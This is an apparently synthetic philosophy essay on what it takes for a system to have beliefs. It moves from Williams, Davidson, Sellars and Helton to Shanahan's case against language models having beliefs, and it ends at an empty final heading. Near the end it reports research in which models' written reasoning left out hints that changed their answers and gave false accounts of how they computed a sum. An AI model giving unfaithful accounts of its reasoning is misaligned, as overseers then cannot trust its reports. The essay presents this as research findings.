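# What it takes for a system to have beliefs: truth, justification and contact with the world

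## What a belief is, and what a sequence predictor is

To believe something is to take it to be true. Most beliefs are mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. We can believe such things without thinking about them. Philosophers have long argued about what else a creature needs before it can believe anything, and the argument now extends to language models, which produce fluent statements on almost any subject. The example used here is a similarly mundane belief, that a certain bridge is closed.

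### The bridge

On Monday an inspector finds a crack in one pier of a town's road bridge. The council closes the bridge and puts up a sign on the approach road. On Tuesday Ruth, who drives to work that way, sees the sign and takes the long way round.

Ruth's belief that the bridge is closed is a state of Ruth. The sentence "The bridge is closed" is a string of words, which she may never say aloud. The sentence expresses a *proposition*, something true or false depending on how things are, and a French sentence with the same meaning expresses the same one. That proposition is also the *content* of Ruth's belief, which is what she takes to be so. Her evidence for it is the sign. The fact that makes her belief true is that the bridge is closed, and this would be a fact even if she didn't believe it.

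A belief is distinct from its truth, the evidence for it and the sentence that expresses it. Suppose that on Friday the council reopens the bridge but the road crew forgets to take down the sign. Ruth's belief and her evidence stay the same, but the belief is now false because something outside her has changed. If a neighbour who knows about the reopening tells her that the bridge is closed, to keep traffic off his street, he says the sentence without believing it.

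Believing that the bridge is closed does not close it. If every driver in town shared Ruth's mistake, the bridge would still be open, but no cars would use it. The council can close the bridge by declaring it closed, but that declaration is an order and not a belief. Beliefs do sometimes help to make themselves true. The council might notice that the bridge is empty and decide to shut it for good. Even then, the council's decision closes the bridge, and Ruth's belief only helps to cause that decision.

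A belief must therefore be the kind of state that can be false. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) illustrates this with a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represents whatever sets it off, then it represents "fly or bee" and is correct every time. It is then only an effect of its causes and doesn't represent anything in particular as being so. Similarly, if Ruth's state had the content "the bridge is closed or someone has left a sign up", it would have been correct on Friday, but it would not have helped her decide which way to drive. The requirement applies to the kind of state, not to each instance of it. The belief that two and two make four cannot be false, but the person who has it can get other sums wrong.

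Other attitudes can have the same content as a belief without being mistaken when that content is false. Ruth might imagine that the bridge is closed, or hope that it is. If the bridge is open, her imagining isn't wrong and her hope is merely disappointed. But her belief that it is closed is mistaken, and she ought to change it to match the facts.

### Belief aims at truth

Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth. The phrase comes from Bernard Williams's essay "Deciding to Believe", in *Problems of the Self* (1973), which lists five features of belief. Williams had plain factual beliefs in mind, not religious or moral convictions.

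The first of the five is that beliefs aim at truth, and Williams means three things by this. First, we can assess a belief, unlike a habit, as true or false. Second, to believe that the bridge is closed is to believe that this is true, so a person who recognises the belief as false thereby gives it up. Third, to say "I believe the bridge is closed" is to make a slightly guarded claim about the bridge. That is why "I believe the bridge is closed, but it isn't" sounds absurd, while "Ruth believes the bridge is closed, but it isn't" is an ordinary remark. The philosopher G. E. Moore made this puzzle famous.

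The remaining features tie belief to speech, evidence and action. The simplest expression of a belief is an assertion, such as "It's closed", which is about the bridge, not the speaker. Asserting something is neither necessary nor sufficient for believing it, since people never voice most of their beliefs, and the neighbour asserted something he did not believe. Beliefs can also rest on evidence. Williams reads this causally. Ruth believes the bridge is closed *because* she believes what the sign says, and if she stopped believing the sign, she would, other things being equal, stop believing the bridge is closed. Beliefs also help to explain what people do, but only together with some assumption about what they want. In Williams's example, a man who walks onto a bridge with a firm step shows that he believes it is safe, assuming he does not want to end up in the river.

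Williams thought that creatures without language can have beliefs, but that those beliefs have less definite content. A rabbit that flees from a fox mask has taken the mask for something, but it is hard to know how to even begin deciding whether it took the mask for a fox or only for a predator. With a person, we can draw on what they say, and so on the concepts they use to understand the world.

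The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* distinguishes several readings of the metaphor that belief aims at truth. On one reading, the aim is a goal, which is either the believer's own or the function of the believer's cognitive system. On another, it is a norm that makes a state a belief, much as the rules of chess make moving a piece of wood a chess move. Minimalists think there is less to the aim than either of these. The choice matters greatly for machines, because a system could have parts whose function is to track the truth without having any notion of truth, but it could hardly *intend* to believe only truths without that notion.

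Some readers think one of Williams's claims is too strong. *Believing Against the Evidence* describes compelled beliefs, which a person cannot abandon despite judging, all things considered, that they ought to. In one example, a blow to the head leaves someone convinced that Tom is in the bar, with no reason to think so. The objection is more persuasive for beliefs a person judges unsupported than for those they judge false, since judging a belief false already means believing the opposite. But it does establish that people can keep a belief after seeing that they have no good grounds for it.

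A belief, then, need not be justified. *Justification* is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, such as evidence, reasons or a reliable source, and plenty of real beliefs have none. Ruth could have come to think the bridge was closed because of a dream. Nor could every belief rest on a further belief, because, as Williams points out, no one could then form a first belief; perception has to supply some directly. Philosophers do dispute whether a believer must have some general capacity to check what it takes to be true, to give reasons for it, or to revise it when the evidence changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a version of this requirement to Helton and Flores, who argue that believing entails a capacity to update one's beliefs rationally. Ruth meets the general requirement even though her belief came from a dream, because she can still drive to the river and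 check.

### Knowledge and stored information

Knowledge requires more than belief, because nobody can know that the bridge is closed if it is open. On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. Extending Ruth's example shows a problem with this analysis. Suppose that on Saturday, with the old sign still standing, a lorry hits the parapet and the police shut the bridge. Ruth drives up, sees the sign, and concludes that the bridge is closed. She has a good reason for her belief, but it is true only by luck. Cases like this, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, have persuaded most philosophers to amend the traditional analysis.

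There is no agreed replacement. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, set out five definitions and try to apply each to language models. One defines knowledge as true belief that coheres with everything else the system believes, and another treats it as a primitive notion that cannot be broken down into belief plus other conditions. When they surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions favoured different definitions. So a dispute over whether a model "knows" something may be about what the word means, and it doesn't settle whether the model has beliefs.

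Williams went further and argued that knowledge can exist without belief. He imagined a machine that gathers information through sensors, draws something like inferences from it and prints the results as claims. He accepted that this machine *knows* when an aircraft leaves, because people mostly use "know" to pick out a reliable source of information, but he called its inner states "B-states" because he didn't think it believed anything. For Williams, full belief requires being able to decide whether to say what one believes, keep quiet or say something else. The machine can't do this, because its B-states lead directly to its print-outs, and a mismatch between the two can only be a malfunction.

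Information can also be stored without being believed. The council's filing cabinet contains the closure order but has no beliefs about the bridge. Human memory produces harder cases. Williamson, in *Knowledge and Belief*, describes a quiz contestant, Kerry, who thinks she knows nothing about Chinese history. Answers pop into her head and she offers them as random guesses. They are all correct, because a book she once read has left traces in her memory. One might say that Kerry knows these things without believing them, though Williamson sees problems with that description. At the least, the traces don't function as beliefs usually do, since she would not rely on them for anything that mattered.

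The traces lack the causal role of a belief. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, theories that define belief by its causal role specify what typically produces a belief (mostly evidence), what actions it leads to, and how it interacts with other mental states. The order in the filing cabinet has none of these connections of its own. Finding that a network contains information about some fact doesn't show that the network uses it in any of the ways that would make it a belief.

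### From next-token predictor to robot

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of numerical weights that turns an input into an output. It works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the weights, over enormous quantities of text, so that the network gets better at one task, which is to estimate

P(next token | earlier tokens)

or, written out for the token in position i, P(tᵢ | t₁, t₂, …, tᵢ₋₁). The bar means "given". For every token in a fixed vocabulary, the network computes how probable it is that this token comes next, given all the ones before it. Fed the words "The bridge is", it might give "closed" a probability of 0.6 and "open" 0.3, and spread the remaining 0.1 over everything else. A *bare sequence predictor* is a trained network that does this and has nothing around it.

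On its own, such a network outputs only a list of probabilities for the next token. To get text, a separate procedure picks one token, adds it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in, repeatedly. The procedure can always take the most probable token, or it can *sample*, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. With the probabilities above, sampling would produce "The bridge is closed" in about six runs out of ten and "The bridge is open" in about three, from the same network with the same weights and the same input. Sampling turns a range of possibilities into one definite sentence, and it is not obvious that anything in the network amounts to a commitment to that sentence.

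The network's 0.6 is the probability of a word given the words before it, and those words may be the opening of a novel. This is different from a *credence* about an actual bridge. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, usually explained in terms of betting. For example, someone with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. How much a stretch of text reveals about an actual bridge can be calculated separately.

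The formula also does not specify how the network computes P(next token | earlier tokens), which it could do in many ways, some much more sophisticated than others. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that because training rewarded a model for predicting tokens, that is all the model does.

Most people never use a predictor on its own. They use larger systems that contain one, and these systems can be arranged in levels. We can ask a system at each level whether the bridge is closed.

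- The bare predictor, if something samples from it, continues the text. It may answer, or it may add three more questions of the kind that appear on a local forum.
- A chat assistant adds a conversation loop, which marks off the user's words from the system's and keeps a record of the exchange. It gives an answer.
- A tool-using agent can also run searches, consult databases and execute programs, and put the results into the sequence before it answers. It can look up the council's list of road closures.
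- A robot adds cameras and motors. It can go to the river.

*Post-training*, the further training that rewards answers judged helpful, accurate or successful, usually happens between the bottom rung and the next. Unlike a step up the ladder, it changes the network's weights and adds nothing around the network. A post-trained network without its conversation loop still maps tokens to probabilities. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan uses a ladder much like this one to argue that the bare predictor has no beliefs, though he is more open to the systems above it having them.

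Philosophers who deny that some or all of these systems have beliefs tend to appeal to one of three conditions: the system must be answerable to a standard of truth outside itself, it must be able to check or justify what it takes to be true, or its states must have the right kind of link to the things they are about. Ruth meets all three without trying, which is partly why human examples do so little to show which of them belief requires. Other cases meet one condition without meeting another. A weather vane responds reliably to the wind but cannot check anything. A prisoner with a stack of old newspapers can compare one report with another but cannot go and look at the bridge.

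Each condition has weaker and stronger forms. The outside standard might require only that the system's states be true or false, or it might require that the system itself grasp the difference between being right and seeming right. Williams's machine had sensors, inferences and states that could be false, so it came close to meeting the weaker forms of all three conditions, but he still did not call its states beliefs. Other philosophers think that the conditions are too strict, and that the right pattern of behaviour or of inner states is enough. It remains open which of these conditions, if any, a system must meet to believe that the bridge is closed, and on which rung of the ladder it first does so.

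## Views on which a believer must grasp error and answer for its reasons

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued, in essays collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), that nothing could have beliefs without knowing that its beliefs can be false. He also thought that only creatures with a language could know this, so on his view dogs and babies have no beliefs. Philosophers who follow Wilfrid Sellars instead emphasise the ability to give reasons for what one takes to be true. Both demands are probably too strong as they stand, but weaker versions are much harder to dismiss.

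### Davidson's argument

Believing, hoping, fearing and wanting are *propositional attitudes*, which are different ways of relating to a proposition. Davidson's argument that they all depend on language has three premises, which Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, quotes from the 1982 essay "Rational Animals". Lightly reworded, they are:

1. Every propositional attitude requires a background of beliefs.
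2. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.

Together they imply that a creature without language has no propositional attitudes at all.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Davidson points out that someone who wonders whether she is looking at a black snake must already have beliefs about snakes, such as that they are animals, have no feet and are smaller than mountains. She could lack any one of these beliefs, but if she lacked enough of them, it would no longer be clear that she was wondering about a snake. Desires also depend on beliefs, since nobody wants to go to the opera without some idea of what it would be like. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore have disputed the general doctrine behind this, that a thought gets its content partly from its relations to other thoughts. But the first premise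 requires only the modest claim that nobody can have just one thought.

Premise 2 is more contentious. To motivate it, Davidson imagines designing a robot to survive in hostile terrain. It has sensors and defensive strategies, finds its own energy, and learns. The robot can make mistakes, but only from the point of view of its designers, who built it for a purpose. Nothing in the description gives the robot the idea of a mistake. Similarly, when an earthworm eats poison, the poison has stimulated it to eat, but the earthworm has not mistaken the poison for food. A creature could even have an internal map of its surroundings without any idea that it was a map, and so without any idea that the map might be wrong.

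The argument from here to premise 2 depends on the concept of truth. Nobody can take a proposition to be true without knowing what its being true would amount to, and Davidson thinks that knowing this requires the concept of *objective truth*, meaning truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The concept of belief is the concept of a state that can be true or false in this way, so a creature that has one of these concepts also has the other.

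This argument skips a step. Knowing what it would be for the bridge to be closed might only involve telling closed bridges from open ones and drawing the right conclusions about how to get to work. Having a general idea of truth, which applies to every proposition, seems like a further achievement. Davidson would reply that if telling things apart were enough for having concepts, we would have to credit sunflowers with the concepts of day and night. He is right about sunflowers, but many cases lie between a sunflower and a person who has the concept of truth, and the argument gives no reason to think that none of them involves belief. Davidson himself says that there is a continuum of cases and little point in deciding where on it thought begins.

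### Surprise

Davidson took the capacity for surprise as a sign that a creature has the concept of belief. In an example that Ludwig quotes, a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, reaches in and finds nothing. If he is surprised, he has come to believe that his earlier belief was false, and so he has the idea of a reality independent of his beliefs. Davidson didn't think surprise explains where we get this idea, because a creature must already have it to be surprised. But surprise shows in behaviour, so we can use it to look for the concept of belief in creatures that can't talk.

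Developmental psychologists have looked for something like surprise in infants. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy on a small stage, raised a screen in front of it, and let them watch a hand put a second toy behind the screen. When the screen came down, the infants saw either two toys or, because an experimenter had secretly removed one, only one. They looked longer when there was only one. Researchers have found similar effects in monkeys. If looking longer is a sign of surprise, and surprise requires the concept of belief, then infants and monkeys have that concept without language, and premise 3 is false.

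Davidson could reply that this isn't surprise in his sense. The looking times show that what the infants saw did not match what they expected, but not that any infant thought, even inarticulately, "I was wrong". This reply has some force, since a burglar alarm also registers a change in a room, and nobody thinks the alarm has revised a belief.

Young children are a problem for this reply, because many of them seem to lack the concept of belief if having it requires the ability to think about beliefs as such. In the standard test, the false-belief task, a child watches someone put a toy away and leave, sees another person move the toy, and has to say where the first person will look for it. Children mostly fail until they are about four. Yet a two-year-old will say "I think the ball is under the bed" and crawl under the bed to get it, and it would be strange to say she has no belief about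 the ball. Some looking-time studies suggest that infants keep track of other people's false beliefs in their second year, though attempts to replicate the results have had mixed success. If the studies are right, children have the demanding concept of belief before they have much language, which again counts against premise 3. If the studies are wrong, toddlers have beliefs without the concept, which counts against premise 2.

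We can keep a weaker version of Davidson's requirement, on which a creature's states must give way when the things they are about turn out to be otherwise, but the creature needs no concept of what is going on. When Wynn's screen came down, the infants saw one toy where they had expected two, and presumably they stopped expecting the second. A daydream about two toys would not have to change in this way. The weaker requirement therefore still separates states that have to answer to the world from states that don't, which was the point of saying that a believer must be able to be wrong.

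### Triangulation

Davidson's argument that the idea of error needs language, or even company, starts from two puzzles about a creature on its own. Suppose that it makes a certain sound whenever it sees a cow or a convincing fake cow. We could say that it makes mistakes about the fakes, but we could equally say that it makes no mistakes and is sorting things by whether they look like cows, much as the frog's state might represent "fly or bee". The second puzzle is what the creature is responding to, since the cow, the light from the cow and the pattern on the creature's retina all cause the sound.

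Davidson, in *Externalisms*, tries to solve both puzzles by adding a second creature. Creatures A and B each respond to cows in their own way and can see each other doing so, so each comes to associate the other's response with cows. One day A makes its cow sound at a fake cow, while B, who has a better view, does not respond. B can now notice that A has responded without a cow being there. The second creature also helps to settle what the responses are about. The causal chains behind A's and B's responses meet at the cow, though they run through different light and different retinas.

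Davidson called this *triangulation*, after the surveyor's method of finding an object's distance by sighting it from two places. In a passage Ludwig quotes, Davidson says that if he were bolted to the earth, he could tell what direction an object was in but could give no content to the question of how far away it was. He thought a solitary creature was in the same position with respect to objective truth.

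On Davidson's view, the triangle alone doesn't produce thought. Two lionesses cornering a gazelle form a triangle when each watches both the gazelle and the other lioness, but Davidson doesn't credit them with beliefs. He says the same of the African bird that leads human honey-hunters to a hive and corrects their course. The triangle makes the idea of error possible, but to have that idea the creatures must also communicate in a language. Davidson admits that this answer is "not very helpful", since anything with a language already has thoughts, and he doubts that anyone can explain how creatures get from the triangle to the idea of error.

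It is hard to see, then, how the triangle supports premise 3. The lionesses complete it without speaking, so it gives us no reason to think that language, rather than some richer form of joint action, makes the difference. Critics have also charged that triangulation presupposes what it should explain. For B to treat A as a second point of view on the cow, B must already take A to be a separate thing in the world and not just part of how things look to B. But that is the distinction between how things are and how they seem, which B was supposed to get from the triangle. Davidson could answer that he never meant to describe a sequence of steps, because he held that knowledge of oneself, of other people and of a shared world all arise together. That answer avoids the circularity, but it doesn't show that the idea of error comes from other people.

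Ludwig argues that one person can supply both points of view. He describes seeing what looks like a man on a hillside, then walking closer and finding a small withered tree. To keep his beliefs consistent, he has to give one up, and he gives up the earlier one. Ludwig also thinks that a second creature does little to settle what a thought is about. If two people watching the news cry out at the same moment, the common causes of their cries include the picture on the screen, the signal that carried it, the studio that sent it and the event itself. Adding a second viewer rules out the retinas as what the thought is about, because the viewers don't share them, but it doesn't rule out any of the common causes.

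Ruth could find out that she was wrong about the bridge by driving to the river, with nobody else there. Triangulation may still describe how children learn what their words are about, and other people are good at pointing out our mistakes.

### Reasons and reliability

A person who knows that she could be wrong can usually say something about why she thinks she is right. Sellars made this ability central to knowledge in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). If someone looks at a tie and says "This is green", Sellars thought, her remark expresses knowledge only if she reliably says this when green things are in front of her and also knows that her saying so, in that sort of light, is a good sign that something green is there. Calling a state knowledge places it in what he called "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and ask others to do the same.

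This seems to start a regress, since she would need earlier knowledge of her own reliability, and that would need something earlier still. Sellars answered that her first reports as a child didn't express knowledge. As an adult, she can look back on them as evidence that she is reliable, though she couldn't have used them that way at the time.

Robert Brandom, who built a theory of meaning on Sellars's ideas, imagines a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any human observer, but in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and later work, Brandom argues that it does not understand what follows from what. A speaker who calls a traffic light red commits herself to its being coloured, rules out its being green, and may have to defend the claim if challenged. The parrot's squawk commits it to nothing and rules nothing out. On Brandom's view, a claim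 gets its content from its connections to other claims, so the parrot neither says nor believes that anything is red.

John McDowell asks how experience can enter this web of reasons. If seeing the sign merely *caused* Ruth to believe that the bridge is closed, as a knock on the head might, it would excuse her belief but not justify it. But if only other beliefs can justify a belief, her beliefs could all cohere and still have nothing to do with the world. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell concludes that experience must already present things as being a certain way, for example that there is a sign across the road, so that it can count for or against what she believes. He also thinks that using experience as a reason requires a thinker who can ask whether the reason is a good one.

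Infants and animals are a problem for all three views. Sellars can reply that he was writing about knowledge, not belief. McDowell allows that a dog is sensitive to features of its surroundings, but denies that it has reasons in the full sense. That denial is more plausible for a dog than for the two-year-old who has found her ball under the bed but can't say anything about how reliable her eyes are.

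*Reliabilism* offers a simpler account of her. Alvin Goldman's "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979) proposed that, roughly, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say anything about that process. The child's eyesight qualifies, and so does the memory of an adult who knows when the town bridge opened but has forgotten where she learned it. Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power or that it is even possible. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. His belief is true and reliably produced, but from his point of view it is no better than a hunch, and many philosophers think he is not justified in holding it.

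Both sides of the dispute over Norman take for granted that he *believes* the President is in New York, much as Ruth could believe something because of a dream. For the question of what belief requires, that shared assumption matters more than the verdict on Norman. But reliability isn't enough to make something a believer, because thermometers and the parrot are reliable too. What remains of the demand for reasons is the claim that the believer as a whole must have some general capacity to let reasons affect what it thinks.

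### Whether a belief must be able to change

In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores takes up a weaker version of Sellars's idea and suggests that the concept of belief is meant to pick out the states that belong in the space of reasons. A state belongs there if its owner has the capacity to update it rationally in response to evidence. The owner needn't be able to cite the evidence, which makes it much easier for an animal to qualify as a believer.

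Helton (2020) gives the most developed argument for a requirement of this kind in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*. Helton argues that rationality requires people to revise a belief when they have strong enough evidence against it and nothing undermines that evidence. But rationality can't require them to revise a state that they can't revise with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have. So if they believe something, they are able to revise that belief.

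The second step is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". To support it, Helton points out that a person who can't read Mandarin isn't irrational for failing to change her mind in response to a Mandarin text, even though she could take lessons. The ability to change one's mind need not be voluntary. We can fall asleep or recognise a friend's voice, but not by deciding to. A believer also need not use the ability often, so the view allows for stubborn people. It also allows for beliefs that no possible evidence could count against, such as the belief that nothing is both round and square.

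Helton's hardest case is Sheryl, who believes on excellent evidence that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one view. When the market moves to Sundays, she sees the flyers, her friends tell her, and she wanders into the market one Sunday by accident. She still turns up every Friday with her bags and shopping list. Helton's argument implies that Sheryl does not believe the market is on Fridays. Perhaps she only assumes it, or is in some way pretending.

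Helton accepts that this sounds wrong at first. She replies that the features that make Sheryl's state look like a belief can all occur without belief. Self-deceived people sincerely assert things they don't believe. A person pretending to be an elephant acts on the pretence, and a geometry student draws inferences from a supposition she is trying to refute. Helton also describes Carolyn, a teenager in a novel, who has all these features at once. Carolyn says that her uncle is a vampire and acts as if he is, because this helps her to live with his abuse of her. Helton doubts that she believes it.

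But Sheryl differs from Carolyn, who has an underlying belief about what her uncle really does that both contradicts her fantasy and sustains it. Sheryl has no such underlying attitude. Her state was a belief the day before the lesion, and it explains her Friday trips in the same way afterwards. Helton also considers a parallel argument that beliefs must be able to *form* in response to good evidence. She rejects it because, if some psychologists are right that people automatically believe whatever they entertain, it would leave humans with few beliefs or none. A critic can likewise object that denying Sheryl's belief is an unacceptable consequence of requiring beliefs to be revisable. Perhaps people ought to revise their beliefs when they can, and the obligation lapses when an injury takes the ability away, leaving the belief in place.

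The philosopher Michael Bishop raised other problems in a reply to an earlier version of the argument, Helton's *The Revisability View of Belief*. In one case, two people have identical lesions, but only one of them ever comes across evidence that the market has moved. The earlier version seemed to count only the person who never meets this evidence as a believer. The 2020 paper avoids this by making belief depend on whether a person *would* revise her view if she met contrary evidence, which neither of them would. Bishop also asked how much effort "can" allows for. A sportswriter might be able to correct a mistaken view about mathematics after twenty seconds' thought, after three hours', or only by giving up everything else in her life for a decade. Any line between these cases looks arbitrary, but it is supposed to determine whether she has a belief.

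Delusions test the requirement that a believer be able to respond to evidence. Patients with delusions are unmoved by evidence that directly conflicts with their delusions, and often explain it away with obvious and strange inventions. Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, reports that some philosophers take delusions to be beliefs and conclude that belief need not respond to evidence at all. Flores thinks the patients have the capacity to respond, but other factors, such as bizarre experiences, stop it from showing. Helton makes a similar allowance by comparing a stubborn belief to a glass wrapped in padding, which is still fragile although it doesn't break when someone hits it. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the requirement harder to test, since a state that never changes might either lack the capacity to respond or have a capacity that something is blocking.

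The requirement looks better as a condition on believers than on individual beliefs. It seems natural to say that Sheryl believes the market is on Fridays, largely because she can revise her views about everything except the market. If *none* of her states could change with the evidence, it would be much less clear that she believed anything.

### What these views ask of a machine

Davidson had no objection in principle to a thinking artefact, but he thought the computers he knew about fell far short, partly because they knew too little. A computer might print out that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but it didn't know what a flight was, where Turin was or that Tuesday was a day of the week. This complaint is now dated. A language model may lack other things, but it can answer questions about flights, Turin and Tuesdays with plenty of connected sentences.

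A language model's grasp of error is harder to assess, because a model trained on human text will produce apologies whether or not it has one. Davidson mentions a more useful sign. Someone who understands the difference between being right and following the crowd is willing to change what she says because the change fits further observations better, and not merely because other people disagree. If a chat assistant says a bridge is closed and then backs down when the user types "Are you sure?", that is weak evidence that it grasps error. The evidence would be stronger if it kept its answer after that question but changed it when the user sent a photograph of this morning's traffic on the bridge. Experimenters have run similar tests, and Shanahan has used Davidson's idea of triangulation to argue about what such systems lack.

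The weaker requirement, that a system register when its expectations fail, seems at first to suit sequence predictors perfectly. In training, a program scores each prediction by how improbable the network found the token that actually came next:

surprisal = −log₂ P(actual next token | earlier tokens)

If the network gives "closed" a probability of 0.6 and the text continues with "closed", the surprisal is about 0.74 bits. If the text continues with "open", which the network gave 0.3, the surprisal is about 1.74 bits. The training program then adjusts the weights to lower such scores, changing the network's expectations to better match the outcome.

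But a language model's prediction is tested only against the next word of a text, which may be a novel, whereas Wynn's infants expected a toy and the toy's absence upset that expectation. In ordinary use after training, the model's weights also stay fixed when a prediction fails, though each new word affects later predictions. A robot that expects a barrier across the road, points its camera there and changes its route when it finds none is closer to the infants than a model that only predicts text, even if the robot has never written about being wrong.

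Brandom's test gives a different ranking. Unlike the parrot, a language model cannot see red things but can say a great deal about what follows from something's being red. It may lack commitment, though, because sampling from a bare predictor can produce opposite claims on different runs, and there is no one to hold to either. A chat assistant with a record of the conversation can at least be challenged about what it said earlier. McDowell would also require that the photograph of the traffic be a *reason* for the system to change its answer, not just a cause of different output. It is not obvious what experiment would distinguish the two.

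Helton intends her requirement to cover machines, and in the earlier paper she says that what matters is what a machine can do with its own kind of psychological mechanisms. Presumably, then, the test is whether evidence can change a network's answers while its weights stay fixed, and it doesn't help that engineers could retrain the network, just as it doesn't help that a person could learn Mandarin. Her distinction between mental states and the mechanisms that revise them is hard to apply here. In a person, we can say that affection for a friend is a state and the ability to read is a skill. In a network, the same weights store the information and process it, so if an answer doesn't change in response to evidence, it may be unclear whether the obstacle is another belief-like state, which Helton would allow, or a missing ability, which she would not.

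A system that offers good reasons for its answers might not have reached them for those reasons. When Ruth says she believes the bridge is closed because of the sign, the "because" is causal, as Williams insisted, so her explanation is wrong if the sign played no part in her belief. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, the models argued for the answer without mentioning the hint.

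In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found another kind of mismatch when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the one. That explanation would justify the answer, but it does not describe how the model found it.

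People do this too. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position in explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nobody concluded that the shoppers had no beliefs about the stockings, so unfaithful explanations don't show that a system believes nothing, but they do show that we can't tell what its answers depend on from the reasons it gives. To find out whether the sign influenced Ruth, we would have to remove it and see which road she took. That is hard to do with Ruth because she remembers what happened yesterday, but an experimenter can delete one sentence from a model's input and repeat the same question any number of times.

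## The argument that a bare sequence predictor has no beliefs

Davidson asked whether a creature without language could believe anything, and language models raise almost the reverse question of whether a system can produce fluent language without believing anything. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argued that neither a bare sequence predictor nor a simple chatbot built around one has beliefs. A journal version followed in 2024, and late that year he published a note explaining that some readers had misunderstood him. Critics have found real faults in his claims about prediction, but his points about passivity and access to the world are harder to answer.

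### Three prompts and a question about Rwanda

In Shanahan's three examples, a language model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire".

For a human reader, these continuations have different relationships to truth. Armstrong really walked on the Moon, while Frodo went back to the Shire only in Tolkien's novels. "Twinkle twinkle little star" hardly states anything, and the only relevant fact is that the words occur in a nursery rhyme. But in all three cases the network's task is to estimate what is likely to come next in human text. It might well give "little" a higher probability than "Neil", but this would not make the rhyme more certain than the Moon landing.

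In his other main example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob thinks it's Burundi. He is often wrong about such things, so she also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might say that Bob and BOT both knew. But Bob understands that Alice asked him something, has some idea of what she wants to find out, and means to tell her. If she doubted him, he could look at a map, ask someone better informed or try to think it through.

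BOT's conversation loop instead inserts Alice's question into a longer text. That text describes a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent, gives a few sample questions with answers, and stops where BOT's answer should go. The network then continues the text, much as it would continue a play script. Shanahan thinks BOT doesn't know, in any meaningful sense, that a person asked the question or that anyone will read the reply.

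### The argument in steps

Reconstructed from the paper, the argument about belief has six steps:

1. All that a bare language model does is assign probabilities to the tokens that might come next.
2. Sentences that state something have no special role in this task. Only the people who wrote the training text, or who read the output, treat them as true or false.
3. A system can have beliefs about the world only if it can tell truth from falsehood, which requires an ability to update its beliefs in the light of evidence from the world.
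4. The bare model has nothing outside itself to measure its words against. It cannot observe the world, and it cannot check whether other speakers agree.
5. So the bare model has no beliefs about the world.
6. A conversation loop doesn't supply the missing abilities, so a simple chat assistant has no such beliefs either.

Step 3 resembles Helton's requirement, but Shanahan applies it to the system as a whole and not to each belief, so Sheryl would pass.

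He judges the bare model and BOT differently. He thinks it is a *category mistake* to say that the bare model believes something. A category mistake applies a description to the wrong kind of thing, as in asking how heavy Tuesday is. Perhaps the network "knows" that the word "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The network "knows" in the same way that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", and the words "twinkle twinkle little" don't express a claim that anyone could know.

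The rhyme shows that knowing the next word is different from knowing a fact, but not that the network has only the first kind of knowledge, since plenty of people can recite the rhyme and also know where Burundi is. Stoljar and Zhang try to show that it does, in a 2025 argument reported by Millière and Buckner. They argue that a language model could at best infer facts about bananas from facts about the word "bananas", such as how probable it is at a given point in a text. Those inferences would be so bad that the model could not count as thinking about bananas, because thought has to be at least somewhat rational. This argument assumes that the network's states are all about words, which is the point in dispute.

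Shanahan thinks we can ask whether BOT, the whole system, has beliefs without making a category mistake. He answers no, because BOT cannot use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do. He does not rule out that a more elaborate system might deserve to be described as having beliefs.

### Shanahan's clarification

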